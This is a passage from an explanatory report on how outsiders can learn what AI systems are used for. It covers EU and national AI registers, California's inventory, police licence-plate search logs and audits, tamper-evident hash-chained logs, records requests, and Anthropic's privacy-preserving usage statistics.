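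| Frontier-developer laws | Developing a very powerful model, or a serious safety incident | The developer | Safety plans | Smaller developers | State authorities, with fines |

In most of these regimes, the organisation that would have to declare a system also decides whether the system must be declared. It can therefore keep a system off the register by lying or by reading the definition narrowly.

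### What the EU database will contain

The EU's AI Act classes many systems as high-risk because of what they are used for. Annex III lists these uses, which include screening job applicants and deciding who receives public benefits. Article 49 requires the supplier to register such a system before putting it on the market. A public body must also register its own use before it starts using one.

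The supplier's entry will be fairly informative. The European Commission's *Annex VIII* lists the fields, including the system's intended purpose, the data it uses, its operating logic, the countries where it is available and its instructions for use. The public body adds contact details, a link to the supplier's entry and summaries of two impact assessments, one on fundamental rights and one on data protection. The public body has no field for explaining in its own words what it does with the system, and the link leads to the use the supplier described.

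The summary of the fundamental-rights assessment may reveal more. According to the European Commission's *Article 27*, public bodies and some private companies must write this assessment before they first use a high-risk system. It covers the process in which they will use the system, how long and how often they will use it, who is likely to be affected, and how people can complain. This improves on the US inventory, which has no field for frequency. But the assessment describes planned use, and operators have to update it only if they think something has changed.

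The full rights assessment goes to the national regulator, while the public sees a summary of its findings. Since July 2026, the operator has been allowed to replace parts of the assessment with references to its data-protection assessment, according to the amended text in the Future of Life Institute's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026). This avoids duplicate work, but someone who obtains the rights assessment may need the second document to understand it.

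Private operators don't have to register their use of AI systems, according to the European Commission's *Frequently Asked Questions*. If a supermarket chain screens job applicants with a registered product, the database will list the product but not the supermarket. The Commission's *Welcome to the High-Risk AI Systems Database* nevertheless offers "a comprehensive view of AI systems deployed across the EU". The website is still labelled "POC", presumably for "proof of concept".

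### Notices to the people affected

The woman whose messages the agency summarised would learn more from a personal notice than from a database. The European Commission's *Article 26* requires operators of listed high-risk systems to tell people when those systems make or help make decisions about them. Employers must tell affected workers and their representatives before using such a system at work. Operators must also keep any of the system's automatic logs that they control for at least six months.

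If the agency in the running example were in the EU, the fraud team's use would probably count as high-risk, because it helps decide who keeps a benefit. The agency would then have to register that use and notify claimants. The organisers of demonstrations might get no notice. Annex III covers profiling by or for the police, but a benefits office that compiles a watch list on its own initiative may not match any of the listed uses. The surveillance could still break data-protection law, but the database would contain only the fraud team's entry.

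Article 26 bars public bodies from using high-risk systems that are missing from the database, and outsiders could easily spot a violation. A journalist who finds a benefits-scoring product in a contract but not in the database can ask the agency why, without first proving how staff use it.

### Police, migration and national security

Journalists can't look up most police and border systems in the EU database. Suppliers and public bodies must register high-risk systems for law enforcement, migration, asylum and border control in a secure section that only the European Commission and certain national authorities can read.

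These entries are also shorter. The supplier leaves out the description of the data and operating logic, and the police force leaves out the summaries of both assessments. A supplier that judges its police product not to be high-risk doesn't have to record which exception it relies on. A regulator will therefore see less in the database about a police force's system than a parent can see about a school's. The regulator can fill some of the gap with the rights assessments that operators normally have to send it, and with the records police must keep each time they search recorded footage for a face.

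Some of this secrecy is reasonable, because a public entry could help a smuggler work out which crossing uses a particular detection tool. But a yearly count of the restricted entries in each country would reveal very little, and would at least let outsiders ask why one police force had registered forty systems and another none.

Military systems are not included in the database. The Act, as reproduced in Mishcon de Reya's *Article 2*, excludes AI used "exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes", whatever kind of organisation uses it. A private contractor that uses AI to select targets for an army is therefore exempt, just as the army is.

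The word "exclusively" limits the exclusion. Suppose a counter-terrorism unit uses a face-search tool for intelligence work and lends it to detectives investigating burglaries. The burglary work should fall under the Act. But Verfassungsblog, a forum for constitutional lawyers, notes that national security and public security are hard to separate in practice. The unit would probably make the first judgment itself, and nobody outside would know. A system missing from the public database may be exempt, registered in the restricted section, not high-risk in its supplier's opinion, or unlawfully unregistered.

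### What the 2026 omnibus changed

The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the digital omnibus, amended the AI Act and entered into force on 27 July 2026. Its biggest effect on outsiders is to delay the main duties for high-risk systems, which were due to apply from 2 August 2026. They will now apply from 2 December 2027 to the uses listed in Annex III, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in regulated products such as medical devices.

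The omnibus didn't postpone the registration article itself. But according to a Council of the European Union explanation of the proposal, no system counts as high-risk until the classification rules apply. The duty to register therefore has no practical effect before December 2027, so an empty database today is not evidence that anyone is hiding anything.

If a supplier puts a system on the market before the new rules apply, the Act will generally cover it only after its design changes significantly. This exemption extends to copies of the same model sold after the deadline. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 regardless, but a benefits tool introduced in 2027 could lawfully stay off the register until then. A private employer's tool could stay off indefinitely if its design never changed significantly.

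The Act also requires suppliers to register systems that fall within a listed area but that they judge not to be high-risk, for example because the systems only do preparatory work for a human. The Commission proposed dropping this requirement, and the EU's data-protection bodies objected that this would undermine accountability and public trust, according to the law firm Taylor Wessing. Another law firm, A&O Shearman, reported that the Council and Parliament both put the requirement back.

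The final text keeps the duty but deletes two fields from the form, one for a short summary of why the supplier considered the system not to be high-risk and one for the countries where it was available. Statewatch's *Annex II* preserves the original wording. The supplier must still name the legal exception it relies on and write a full assessment, which national authorities can request.

Without the summary, outsiders will find it harder to check a supplier's claim to an exception. Suppose a charity uses a tool to sort asylum seekers' housing requests, and the tool's supplier claims that it does only preparatory work. With the summary, a campaigner could have compared the supplier's reasoning with what caseworkers told her. Now she will see from the entry which exception the supplier claims, but not why, or whether anyone in her country can buy the tool. She will still know that the tool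 exists and whom to ask, which she would not have known under the Commission's proposal.

Under the omnibus, the Commission's AI Office will usually supervise a company that makes both a general-purpose model and the system built on it. The office can enter business premises, copy records and demand access to the system. But a public agency that uses the system remains under its national regulator, so the office best placed to understand the product will not supervise how the agency uses it. The Act also lets each country decide how far to fine its own public bodies.

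### Registers in Britain, the Netherlands and Canada

Britain's Algorithmic Transparency Recording Standard is a form on which public bodies describe their algorithmic tools. In February 2024, the government made it mandatory for central departments through policy rather than statute. In March 2025, the House of Commons Public Accounts Committee reported that only 33 records had appeared by January. Most departments had yet to publish much, so the number of records did not show how many tools the government had.

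The Dutch government opened its algorithm register in December 2022. It covers simple rule-based programs as well as AI, so it can list hundreds of algorithms and still omit most of the government's AI systems. In 2024, the Netherlands Court of Audit asked 70 central government organisations what AI they were using or trying out. They reported 433 systems, of which only about 5% (roughly 22) were in the register.

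The court relied on the organisations' own answers, so the true coverage may have been even lower. Registration was voluntary at the time, and the organisations evidently told an auditor about many systems they had not publicly registered.

Canada launched its federal AI register in November 2025 with more than 400 systems from 42 institutions. An older rule, the Directive on Automated Decision-Making, requires institutions to publish an impact assessment before they use a system to make or support administrative decisions. These assessments contain much more detail than register entries but cover fewer systems. An internal tool that summarises documents, for example, might appear only in the register.

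### California's zero

A California law passed in 2023 requires an annual inventory of "high-risk automated decision systems". These are systems that assist or replace human judgment in decisions with a legal or similarly significant effect, including decisions about education, jobs, health care and criminal justice. An agency therefore can't leave a system out just because a human makes the final decision.

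For the first inventory, the California Department of Technology wrote to 204 agencies and got answers from 198, none of which declared a high-risk system. The department's *High-Risk Automated Decision System* (2025) reported this result to the legislature without challenging it. The same report mentions fraud detection as an example of what automated decision systems do well.

*California admits using high-risk AI* (2026), a CalMatters news story published by KPBS, gives two examples that show the answer was wrong. The prison system had used COMPAS, a program that scores prisoners, for at least a decade. The state's employment department had used a fraud-detection system that paused unemployment benefits for 600,000 people between Christmas and New Year in 2020.

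In June 2026, the California Department of Technology's *High-Risk Automated Decision System Inventory* (2026) listed six systems in use, including COMPAS and a fraud detector for unemployment claims. KPBS reports that the department attributed the change from the previous year to more thorough evaluation, including meetings with agencies. But the department says it interviewed only agencies that had declared a system, so the interviews could confirm a declaration or lead an agency to withdraw it, but couldn't uncover a system at an agency that had declared none. Clearer instructions, or embarrassment over the previous year's result, may have contributed more to the change.

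Six agencies withdrew all their declarations after reconsidering. Several were probably right, since cybersecurity software doesn't make decisions about people's lives. The California Science Center's case is harder to judge. It withdrew its entry for Avigilon video-surveillance software after its managers confirmed that the automated features were switched off. An inspector could check that setting in minutes, but a reader of the report has to trust the managers, and someone could turn the features on a day later.

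The remaining entries contain facts that would be hard to learn elsewhere and that give an unemployment claimant or a prisoner's lawyer something specific to challenge. The unemployment fraud detector uses criminal records and the location of people's mobile phones. A prisoner with the highest score on another tool, the California Static Risk Assessment, can't join certain programmes that prepare people for release. If he thinks his score is wrong, he has to appeal to the county that reported his criminal history, because the prison system can't change it.

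The inventory also has gaps that the law allows. It omits the courts, and LAist reports that courts in Los Angeles and Riverside counties have begun testing an AI tool that drafts orders and research memos. The inventory also doesn't mention Poppy, a chatbot for state employees that was due to reach the whole state government in July 2026. Poppy may not count as high-risk when staff use it to draft documents, but a caseworker could ask it whether a claimant's story is plausible. Agencies report systems in the survey, which would miss that use unless the agency knew about it.

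### Laws about frontier developers

California, New York and Illinois also have disclosure laws for companies that develop "frontier" models, the most capable ones, but these laws don't create registers of use. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires large developers to publish their plans for managing catastrophic risks and to report critical safety incidents to the state within 15 days. New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027 and sets a 72-hour deadline for incident reports, with fines of up to $1 million for a first violation, according to The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (2026). A similar Illinois law will require annual independent audits from 2028, according to Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026).

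Outsiders will learn little about customers from these laws. Under SB 53, a developer must publish a new model's intended uses and any general restrictions on using it, but doesn't have to name its customers or explain what they do. The law defines catastrophic risk as a risk of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or causing over $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. Using a model to watch a few hundred organisers would fall far below this threshold. The definition also excludes lawful activity by the federal government, so even a deadly military use would be unlikely to appear in a developer's risk plan.

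### Does a duty to declare deter misuse?

Supporters of registers can argue that a duty to declare changes behaviour even if nobody checks the declarations. An agency that misuses a system could otherwise just stay quiet, but under the duty an official has to sign a false statement and more colleagues have to go along with it. One of them may refuse or talk to a journalist. If the misuse comes out years later, the false declaration will be evidence.

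A legal duty to declare what an AI system is used for could deter forbidden uses by adding a penalty for lying. Suppose an agency values some forbidden surveillance at 10 units, would lose 100 if the public found out, and puts the chance of that at 5%. The expected loss is only 5, so the surveillance seems worthwhile. If a false declaration adds another 150 to the loss on discovery, the expected loss rises to 12.5 and the agency does better to obey. But if the chance of discovery is only 2%, the expected loss falls back to 5. The duty therefore deters very little when discovery is unlikely or when nobody punishes the lie.

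California's first inventory is discouraging on both counts, because agencies gave a false answer that journalists could refute from public sources, and none of them appears to have faced consequences. The argument also assumes that whoever fills in the form knows about the misuse. At the US tax agency, officials left out a contractor's identity checks because they didn't know the contractor was using AI. In the running example, the second team could hide its work from the official who files the agency's declaration, and that official would then sign a false statement in good faith.

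An agency that honestly declares its AI systems can also fare worse than one that stays silent, as the Department of Homeland Security found when it revised its inventory. If only careful agencies get bad headlines, officials may start to interpret the definition of "high-risk" narrowly.

Even so, the duty may restrain projects that need approval from lawyers, buyers and senior managers, since each would have to accept the false declaration. It may also make an agency reconsider a system before anyone outside hears of it. California State University reported dropping a trial of a chatbot for screening job applicants in October 2025. The inventory doesn't give a reason, though, and trials often end because the product works badly.

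A few spot checks would strengthen the deterrent considerably. In California's second survey, 165 agencies declared from the start that they had no high-risk system. If a tenth of them were wrong, an inspector who examined 20 at random would have about a 90% chance of picking at least one that was wrong, but would still have to find the undeclared system there.

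## Logs, records requests and leaks

An inspector who doubts an agency's declaration needs evidence of particular uses, and logs are the most direct kind. Each entry ties a single request to an account and a time, so a few entries can be enough to contradict a declaration. Inventories and registers are less specific because their entries describe categories of use, such as summarising letters in fraud inquiries.

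A useful log entry would record who used the system, when, what they asked for, the reason they gave, what the system returned and what someone did in response. The table compares an ideal entry for the second team in the running example with the search log of Flock Safety, a US company that sells licence-plate cameras to police. Flock is the best-documented case of outsiders learning from such records how people use an AI product.

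| Item | Ideal entry for the second team (invented) | Flock's log |
|---|---|---|
| User | Analyst 22 | The police agency, and until December 2025 the officer's name |
| Time | 4 March, 09:20 | Date and time of the search |
| Query | "Summarise this person's messages and list whom they write to most" | Number of cameras searched, and until December 2025 the licence plate |
| Stated reason | Fraud case 315 | A few words typed by the officer, sometimes a case number, and since December 2025 a type of offence |
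| Output | The summary | No field |
| Action taken | Names added to a watch list | No field |

### What one town's log revealed

Flock's cameras use AI to read the plate of every passing car and note its make and colour. The company operates more than 120,000 of them, according to the ACLU (2026), a civil-liberties group. Police can search the resulting database without a warrant, and most departments let other departments search their cameras. Each department can download a log of every search that included its cameras, so a small town may hold evidence of searches by officers a thousand miles away.

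In 2025, anonymous researchers used a public records request to get this log from the police in Danville, Illinois, and gave it to reporters, whose findings appeared in 404 Media's *ICE Taps into Nationwide AI-Enabled Camera Network, Data Shows*. Local and state police had made more than 4,000 searches on behalf of the federal government or with a possible immigration purpose, entering reasons such as "ICE WARRANT". ICE, the immigration enforcement agency, had no contract with Flock, so nobody could have found this use by reading ICE's contracts.

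Danville's log omits any search that didn't include Danville's cameras, as The Barbed Wire (2025) noted when it counted 307 immigration-related searches by Texas agencies in the log. Other logs fill some of the gaps. 404 Media later reported that one from a university in Indiana contained 38 searches that Florida's wildlife police had labelled "immigration".

The Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), a digital-rights group, used records requests to assemble a much larger collection, covering more than 12 million searches by over 3,900 agencies between December 2024 and October 2025. More than 50 agencies ran hundreds of searches in connection with protests. Police in Lubbock, Texas, searched 5,966 agencies' camera networks for one car and gave the reason as "protest veh". Some of these searches were probably legitimate, including 22 by police in Wichita, Kansas, following up a tip about someone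 planning to harm protesters, but in most cases the officer did not name a crime.

Police also used Flock cameras for more mundane purposes than the ones Flock and its customers promote, which are solving serious crimes and finding missing people. In May 2026, EFF reported that school police in Buford, Georgia, had used them more than 375 times to check whether pupils lived in the district. These checks made up over half of the department's searches between January 2025 and March 2026. Officers at 26 agencies had searched for cars because of noise complaints.

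Buford's school officials defended the checks, which may not have broken any rule. The logs prove that police used the cameras for more than the advertised purposes, but whether a particular search broke a rule depends on local law and the officer's reason for making it.

### A reason of "idk"

The log is poor evidence of why officers ran searches. EFF found that about 20% of the searches it reviewed had vague reasons such as "investigation" or "query". In a collection of 12 million, that is roughly 2.4 million searches, any of which could have concerned a protester, a stolen car or an officer's former girlfriend. There were therefore probably more protest-related searches than the hundreds labelled that way.

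Some officers gave no real reason for their searches. *The High Crime of “LMAO”* (Alajaji and Maass, EFF, 2026) describes an officer in Goshen who searched 82,413 cameras on 7 May 2025 and entered "idk". In December 2025, Flock began requiring officers to choose an offence from a drop-down menu. *Offense Type Dropdown* (Thomas, 2025) presents the change as a way to get more consistent records. The menu made entries easier to count, but many officers chose "other", according to TechSpot's *Records show police justified Flock license plate searches with answers like "LMAO" and "idk"* (2026).

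Publishing the logs can also make them less informative. After activists put released logs online, a police intelligence centre in the Houston area advised officers to be "as vague as permissible" about their reasons, according to 404 Media's *Police Told to Be ‘as Vague as Permissible’*. The centre worried that people would use the entries to retaliate against police. Officers can follow this advice without breaking any rule, but the entries they leave are almost useless to an auditor.

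An entry can also make a search look worse than it was. Police in Davidson, North Carolina, logged one search as "Employment Background". When EFF asked about it, the chief blamed a "poor choice of words" and said that a background check had turned up a possible violation of a protective order. EFF could not have learned this from the log, and the explanation rests only on the chief's word.

Even the user field can be misleading. EFF reports that local police have run searches for federal immigration officers and in some cases lent them logins. The log would then list a local officer who may never have seen the results.

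A case number is better evidence than a typed reason, because an auditor can compare it with the case file. In *Flock Updates Privacy, Accountability, Security, and Transparency Safeguards*, Flock's chief executive promised to require a case number for every police search by the end of 2026 (Langley, 2026). Officers will be able to skip it in an emergency, but the system will flag those searches for an administrator to review.

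### What the audits found

Official audits have worked best when the rule concerned who searched. California forbids its police to share license-plate data with agencies outside the state. San Francisco's police department checked a year of its log against that rule and found 299 improper searches by federal and out-of-state agencies, as Vân Neely, Fahmy and Rivano Barros (2026) report in *Feds ‘improperly’ accessed S.F. license-plate surveillance data, audit finds*. An auditor could find these searches from the agency names alone, even if the stated reasons were vague. The department said immigration agencies had not directly accessed the data, but they could have received it from an agency that did, and the log has no field for what happened to the results.

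A 2023 Illinois law bars sharing plate data to enforce immigration or abortion laws. Compliance is harder to check because it depends on the purpose of the sharing. Illinois Secretary of State Alexi Giannoulias had his office audit Flock after out-of-state police allegedly used it to look for a woman who had recently had an abortion. Adams (2025), in *Hundreds of police departments use camera company accused of breaking state law*, reports that Giannoulias accused the company of illegally giving US border officers access through a pilot programme. Flock disputed his reading of the law, which sets no specific penalty. The city of Evanston switched its cameras off.

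The logs also exposed errors in Flock's own account. In *Ensuring Local Compliance*, Langley (2025) acknowledged that some of the company's public statements had been inaccurate, and disclosed limited pilots with two federal agencies after reviewing the same logs that customers use. 404 Media's *CBP Had Access to More than 80,000 Flock AI Cameras Nationwide* reported that records from three police departments showed Customs and Border Protection had regularly searched more than 80,000 cameras. One of the departments hadn't realised it was sharing its data with the agency. Flock paused its federal pilots.

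In 2026, Flock introduced software that alerts a police department to searches that look unusual for that department. It can catch misuse even when an officer enters a plausible reason, because it checks the pattern of searches. *Flock camera abuse allegations mount after company rolls out audit tool* (Croft, 2026) describes a wave of cases in Georgia. Savannah fired six police employees after the software flagged possible misuse, and an audit in Conyers led to the arrest of a dispatch supervisor who had allegedly made more than 30 searches for non-police purposes. Flock will require all its police customers to use the software by the end of 2026.

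The software is less likely to catch a department whose normal activity is the problem. More than half of Buford's searches were residency checks, so one more would hardly stand out. The second team in the running example might also go undetected if its whole unit did only the same kind of work.

Atlanta's police audited 115,578 searches and flagged about 79, or 0.07%, for further review, according to *Flock audit finds dozens of questionable searches by Atlanta police officers* (Abusaid, 2026). Misuse may be that rare, or the audit may have missed most of it. The city could find out more by checking a random sample of the unflagged searches against case files, but the sample would need to be large. If the city checked 300 and all were legitimate, up to about 1% of the rest could still be improper, which would be more than 1,100 searches.

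### Why Flock removed the names

While Flock was giving departments better tools for checking their own officers, it was giving outsiders less information. Several departments had released logs without redacting the license plates. 404 Media's *Police Unmask Millions of Surveillance Targets Because of Flock Redaction Error* reports that an activist, Cris van Pelt, combined them into a searchable website, HaveIBeenFlocked, with more than 2.3 million plates. Flock threatened van Pelt through the site's web hosts. In December 2025, Flock removed license plates and officers' names from the logs that departments receive about other agencies' searches, as van Pelt (2025) describes in *Flock Decides Cops Can't Be Trusted with Cop Data*. Flock also lets departments omit the search reason and case number from the copies they release to the public.

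Flock had a good reason to hide the plates, which can identify suspects in open investigations or people an officer was stalking. But removing the names and plates also hides the pattern that reveals a stalker, one officer repeatedly searching for the same car. Van Pelt writes in *Sunlight for the Surveillers* that readers of the published logs spotted suspected stalking by an officer in Joplin, Missouri, which fourteen months of official oversight had missed. The officer no longer works for the city.

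Replacing each name and plate with a random code would preserve the pattern. Flock used to publish codes for officers on some public pages, but HaveIBeenFlocked matched them to names, and Flock then removed the codes. Changing the codes every month would make such matching harder but would also hide patterns that last longer than a month.

### Draft One

Flock kept a log, so outsiders could argue about it. Draft One, a product from the police body camera maker Axon, discards much of the equivalent evidence. It uses a language model to turn the audio from an officer's camera into a draft police report, which the officer edits and submits.

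In July 2025, EFF published an investigation of Axon's AI report-writing tool, based on police reports, emails, department policies, software settings and Axon's manuals. It found that readers often can't tell which parts of a report the AI wrote. If an officer generated several drafts from the same recording, nobody could later check whether the AI had interpreted the audio differently each time. Axon had promoted its audit log as the main source of transparency, but EFF found that the examples it obtained revealed little about how officers used the tool.

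Ars Technica's *Cops’ favorite AI tool automatically deletes evidence of when AI was used* quotes Axon's explanation that Draft One follows existing police practice, in which departments save only the final, approved report. That is a fair description of past practice, but the comparison is weak because officers wrote those discarded drafts themselves. Axon also says that an officer must edit, review and approve every report. The differences between the draft and the final version would be the best evidence of whether he did. If a report states that a man "reached for his waistband", for example, the man's lawyer would want to know whether the officer remembered this or left in a sentence that the model had made up from muffled audio.

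California's SB 524, in force since January 2026, requires police officers to disclose on a report that they used AI to write it and to name the program. The department must keep the first AI draft for as long as it keeps the final report, along with a record of who used the AI and which footage it worked from. The law covers only the first draft, so departments may still discard later ones. It also doesn't make the drafts public. A defence lawyer could seek one in a criminal case, but a journalist might not get it, because California's public records law largely exempts police investigation files.

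### Chaining the entries together

A log is of limited value if someone can change it later. Flock has advertised its log as "tamper-proof". In *The More the Logs Change, the More the Oversight Stays the Same*, van Pelt compared eight copies of the public search log for West Des Moines, Iowa, downloaded in March and April 2026. Between 2.6% and 7.1% of the entries that should have stayed the same differed from one copy to the next. On 23 March, for example, the log included a search made at 20:37 on 4 March. A day later, that entry was gone and a similar one at 20:26 had appeared.

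This could happen without tampering. Van Pelt suggests that Flock may assemble the log from several databases, some of which are sometimes unavailable. The test covered only public logs, and police departments' own copies may be more stable. But an eleven-minute difference could determine whether an officer appears to have been on duty when he made a search.

A *hash chain* makes such changes detectable. The software computes a hash, the short fingerprint described earlier, from each new entry together with the hash of the entry before it. Here are three entries from the agency's log, with invented four-character hashes (real ones are much longer):

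| Entry | What goes into the hash | Result |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | "09:00, analyst 14, summarise letters, case 311" | 7c1e |
| 2 | 7c1e + "09:20, analyst 22, summarise organiser's messages, no case" | b05a |
| 3 | b05a + "09:45, analyst 14, summarise letters, case 318" | 2fd9 |

That evening the agency sends the last hash, 2fd9, to a regulator. In June, before the agency hands over the log, someone changes entry 2 to read "claimant's messages, case 315". This changes the hash of entry 2 to, say, e611. Entry 3 has not changed, but its hash depends on entry 2's hash, so it becomes 90bd. The regulator recomputes the chain, gets 90bd instead of 2fd9 and knows that someone has altered the log. Deleting entry 2 would also change the last hash.

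The regulator needs only one short string a day and sees no private messages until there is a dispute. Somebody outside the agency must hold that string, because if the agency kept the only copy, it could change entry 2, recompute everything after it and present a consistent chain.

Like a single hash, a chain can't reveal a use that never entered the log. If analyst 22 had made the request on a separate copy of the model with logging switched off, entry 3 would have followed entry 1 directly and the regulator would have found nothing wrong. The chain also can't expose a false reason, because it preserves whatever the analyst typed. The regulator would need a second record to find a missing entry, such as the supplier's count of the prompts it received.

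Redaction would also break the chain, but the software can avoid this by hashing each field separately and building the chain from those hashes. A department could then publish the hash of a plate in place of the plate, and readers could still check the chain. It would have to add a secret random number to each plate before hashing it, because otherwise anyone could hash every possible plate and look for a match.

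### Requests, lawsuits and whistleblowers

All of this depends on an outsider being able to get the log. A public records request covers documents that a public body holds, but generally not a private company's own files. The requester usually doesn't have to give a reason. Requesters therefore learned about Flock through its customers, but they couldn't get Draft One's drafts because the police had none to release.

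Requests are also slow. US federal agencies are supposed to respond within 20 working days but often take far longer, and state laws set their own deadlines for local police. The public read about the Goshen officer's search 16 months after he made it. Agencies can withhold material that would reveal investigative methods, trade secrets or classified information, and those exemptions cover much of what an outsider would want to know about surveillance or weapons. Suing may not help much. The Intercept sued for the Pentagon's AI contracts and received many pages with the important parts blacked out.

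A lawsuit over the use itself can reveal more, because a court can order a company or agency to produce internal records and make officials testify under oath. But the person suing has to show that the use harmed them, and people under secret surveillance rarely can. In *Clapper v. Amnesty International USA* (2013), the US Supreme Court rejected a challenge to a surveillance law because the lawyers, journalists and activists who brought it could not show that the government would intercept their communications. The organisers in the running example would have the same problem, since they would need evidence of the second team's work before they could ask a court for more. Even if a case goes ahead, the judge may seal the records.

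Whistleblowers can reveal uses that no log contains, and they may also know the purpose. An analyst, for example, might have heard why a colleague wanted organisers' messages. The public learned of ICE's face-scanning app Mobile Fortify from leaked emails, months before the app appeared in any inventory. But a leak may be partial or hard to authenticate, and the leaker takes a considerable risk.

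In US law, protection for such people depends mainly on whom they tell. The Whistleblower Protection Act covers most civilian federal employees who disclose what they reasonably believe to be illegal conduct, even to a journalist, unless the information is classified or a statute forbids its release. They have to report classified information through official channels, such as an inspector general. A separate statute protects contractors' employees who report to an inspector general or a member of Congress, but not those who go to the press. A supplier's engineer who noticed the second team's prompts would therefore be much safer reporting them to the agency's inspector general than to the press, but the organisers might then never hear about them.

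Requests, lawsuits and leaks also over-represent uses that somebody found objectionable. EFF searched its 12 million entries for words like "protest", and few people leak emails about routine searches for stolen cars. The Institute for Justice's *The IJ Database of ALPR Abuse* (2026) lists more than 100 incidents involving plate readers, including stalking and wrongful stops. The list is good evidence that such misuse happens, but it can't give a rate of misuse, because nobody knows how many incidents went unnoticed. Ranking companies by their number of scandals would also be unfair, because Flock may look worse than its competitors partly because it kept a log that outsiders could request.

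## Usage statistics that protect privacy

Leaks and records requests can't show how common a misuse is. A supplier that runs its own model could measure this, because it holds millions of conversations and software can sort them by what users ask for. But the conversations include details of people's illnesses, debts and business plans, so the supplier can't hand them to a journalist.

Several AI companies publish statistics about users' conversations rather than the conversations themselves. These statistics help show what ordinary customers commonly use AI for, but they are poor evidence that nobody is breaking a rule, because the steps that keep one person's conversation out of the results can also keep out a violation.

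### How Anthropic Insights works

Anthropic has documented its method in unusual detail. Its tool, formerly called Clio and now Anthropic Insights, lets staff study what people do with Claude without reading their conversations. Tamkin, McCain and colleagues (2024), in *Clio*, describe how it works. Suppose a tenant asks Claude to help her write to her landlord about a broken boiler:

1. **Extracting attributes.** The software draws a random sample of conversations. Claude reads each one and answers a set question, such as what task the user wants done, under instructions to leave out names and other identifying details. For the tenant, it might write "help a tenant request a repair".
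2. **Grouping.** Another model converts each answer into a list of 768 numbers, so that answers with similar meanings get similar numbers. A standard algorithm then groups the answers that lie close together. The tenant's might join 400 others about housing disputes.
3. **Dropping small groups.** The software discards any group with too few conversations or too few separate accounts.
4. **Summarising.** Claude reads a sample of the answers in each remaining group, along with similar answers from outside it, and writes a short title and a two-sentence description.
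5. **Privacy review.** Claude rates each description for privacy on a scale of 1 to 5, and the software removes those that could identify a person or a small organisation.

An analyst would see a title such as "Help tenants write to landlords", a description and the number of conversations. At 2024 prices, processing 100,000 conversations cost about $49.

The published accuracy tests date from 2024 and used models that Anthropic has since replaced. Tamkin and colleagues had Claude write 19,476 conversations on 20 known topics, and the tool matched 94% of them to the right topic. It matched 84% in a second set about harmful subjects, such as making illegal drugs. Staff also read 200 real conversations and judged 96% of Claude's summaries accurate. In a separate check of how the tool grouped conversations, about 3% did not clearly belong in their assigned group.

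In a privacy test, a model rated the output of each step for 5,000 conversations. About 10% of the original conversations contained identifying information, compared with 1.5% of the summaries and none of the group descriptions.

The accuracy results are good, but the test with known topics was fairly easy because Claude wrote the conversations it then sorted. None came from a user trying to disguise what they were doing.

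### Three outside teams

In spring 2026, Anthropic let three outside groups design studies of its usage data, which it believes no AI company had done before (Anthropic, 2026). Previously, its own staff had chosen what to ask. The groups were the Social and Language Technologies Lab at Stanford, the Human Information Processing Lab at Oxford, and METR, a nonprofit that evaluates advanced AI models and later placed staff inside Anthropic under a separate arrangement. Each group studied about 250,000 conversations from April and May. Stanford and Oxford used conversations from the Claude.ai chat service, and METR used sessions from Claude Code, a programming tool.

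The researchers submitted questions but saw no conversations. Anthropic ran the questions, checked every group description by hand, and sent back the descriptions and counts. Under the contracts, Anthropic could review the results only to protect users' privacy and its own confidential information, to avoid helping people break its rules, and to check accuracy. The researchers were free to publish findings that embarrassed the company.

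Anthropic's *Appendix to "Enabling independent research on how people use Claude"* (2026) discloses how much it altered or removed:

| Team | Share of groups altered or removed | Share of conversations in those groups |
|---|---|---|
| Stanford | 1.9% | 4.28% |
| Oxford | 3.33% | 3.85% |
| METR | 1.8% | 2.96% |

Anthropic left most descriptions of misuse in the data. It withheld the ones explaining how users got around its safeguards, and gave the researchers a reason each time. The policy is sensible, but someone studying misuse would especially want to see the withheld descriptions, and has to trust Anthropic's account of them.

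The Stanford team found that in over half the conversations, people gave Claude work that affects others or is hard to undo. Earlier research had suggested that people mostly kept such work for themselves. In nearly three quarters of conversations, the person set the direction and Claude assisted. In Oxford's early results, people tended to be more positive when Claude was warm, and to push back when it refused or disagreed. METR's early results suggest that newer models save programmers more time. Oxford and METR were still completing their write-ups when Anthropic announced these findings in August.

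Stanford's result suggests that high-stakes uses are common even among people with personal accounts, which matters to anyone who wants to limit such uses. But the pilot covered only personal accounts. It excluded the Team and Enterprise plans that organisations buy, and the API, through which other companies' software sends requests to Claude. An agency like the one in the running example would normally use one of these, so its second team's requests would not have been in the sample.

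### Errors nobody can check

If a researcher asks, "What problem did the user have with Claude's answer?", Claude has to answer for every conversation, so it will find a problem even when the user was happy. The results will suggest that every user was dissatisfied. Reading twenty of the conversations would reveal the mistake, but the researcher sees only a plausible list of complaints. Anthropic recommends always giving Claude the option of answering "nothing notable".

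The labels can also make conversations look worse than they were. Anthropic instructs Claude to slightly prefer labels that clearly describe harm, because its safety staff need to find harmful uses. Claude may therefore label ordinary legal guidance "uncredentialed legal advice" and a correct answer given without hedging "overconfidence". A journalist who found a group titled "Compile profiles of political activists" could not tell whether it contained surveillance, history essays or both. Anthropic advises against using the groups to measure how common a harm is.

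Anthropic's staff revise badly worded questions over several weeks. The outside teams couldn't do this, because every new set of results would have needed another privacy review. Instead, they practised on WildChat, a public collection of chatbot conversations, where they could compare the answers with the original text. But WildChat contains more casual and creative writing than Claude's traffic, and Anthropic found that some questions that worked well there gave misleading categories on the real data. It removed one of Oxford's questions because it strongly suspected that the wording had produced misleading descriptions.

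Even a well-worded question gives somewhat unstable results. Two runs on the same data produce different groups, and the tool puts each conversation in a single group, although about 10% of Claude.ai conversations cover several topics. Stanford's finding also depends on Claude's judgment of which work was consequential. The team could check that judgment on WildChat but not on the conversations it was counting. The 2024 accuracy figures are little help in assessing it, because they cover only questions about a conversation's topic.

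METR had a better check for one of its questions. It compared Claude's estimates of how long programming tasks would take with the times recorded in an earlier study of developers, and found that the two were correlated. Most questions have no such outside record, so someone would have to read a random sample of the conversations and check the labels against them.

### Could the statistics expose someone?

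Before publishing the pilot's results, Anthropic gave them to privacy specialists at Imperial College London, who spent two weeks trying to identify a user. They had $1,000 in Claude credits and could ask for more. According to Anthropic, they failed to identify anyone, but they linked one group to a popular open-source software project because the group's description resembled the project's own wording. Anthropic didn't consider this a privacy violation, since many unrelated people use the project, but it still plans to raise its minimum group sizes substantially.

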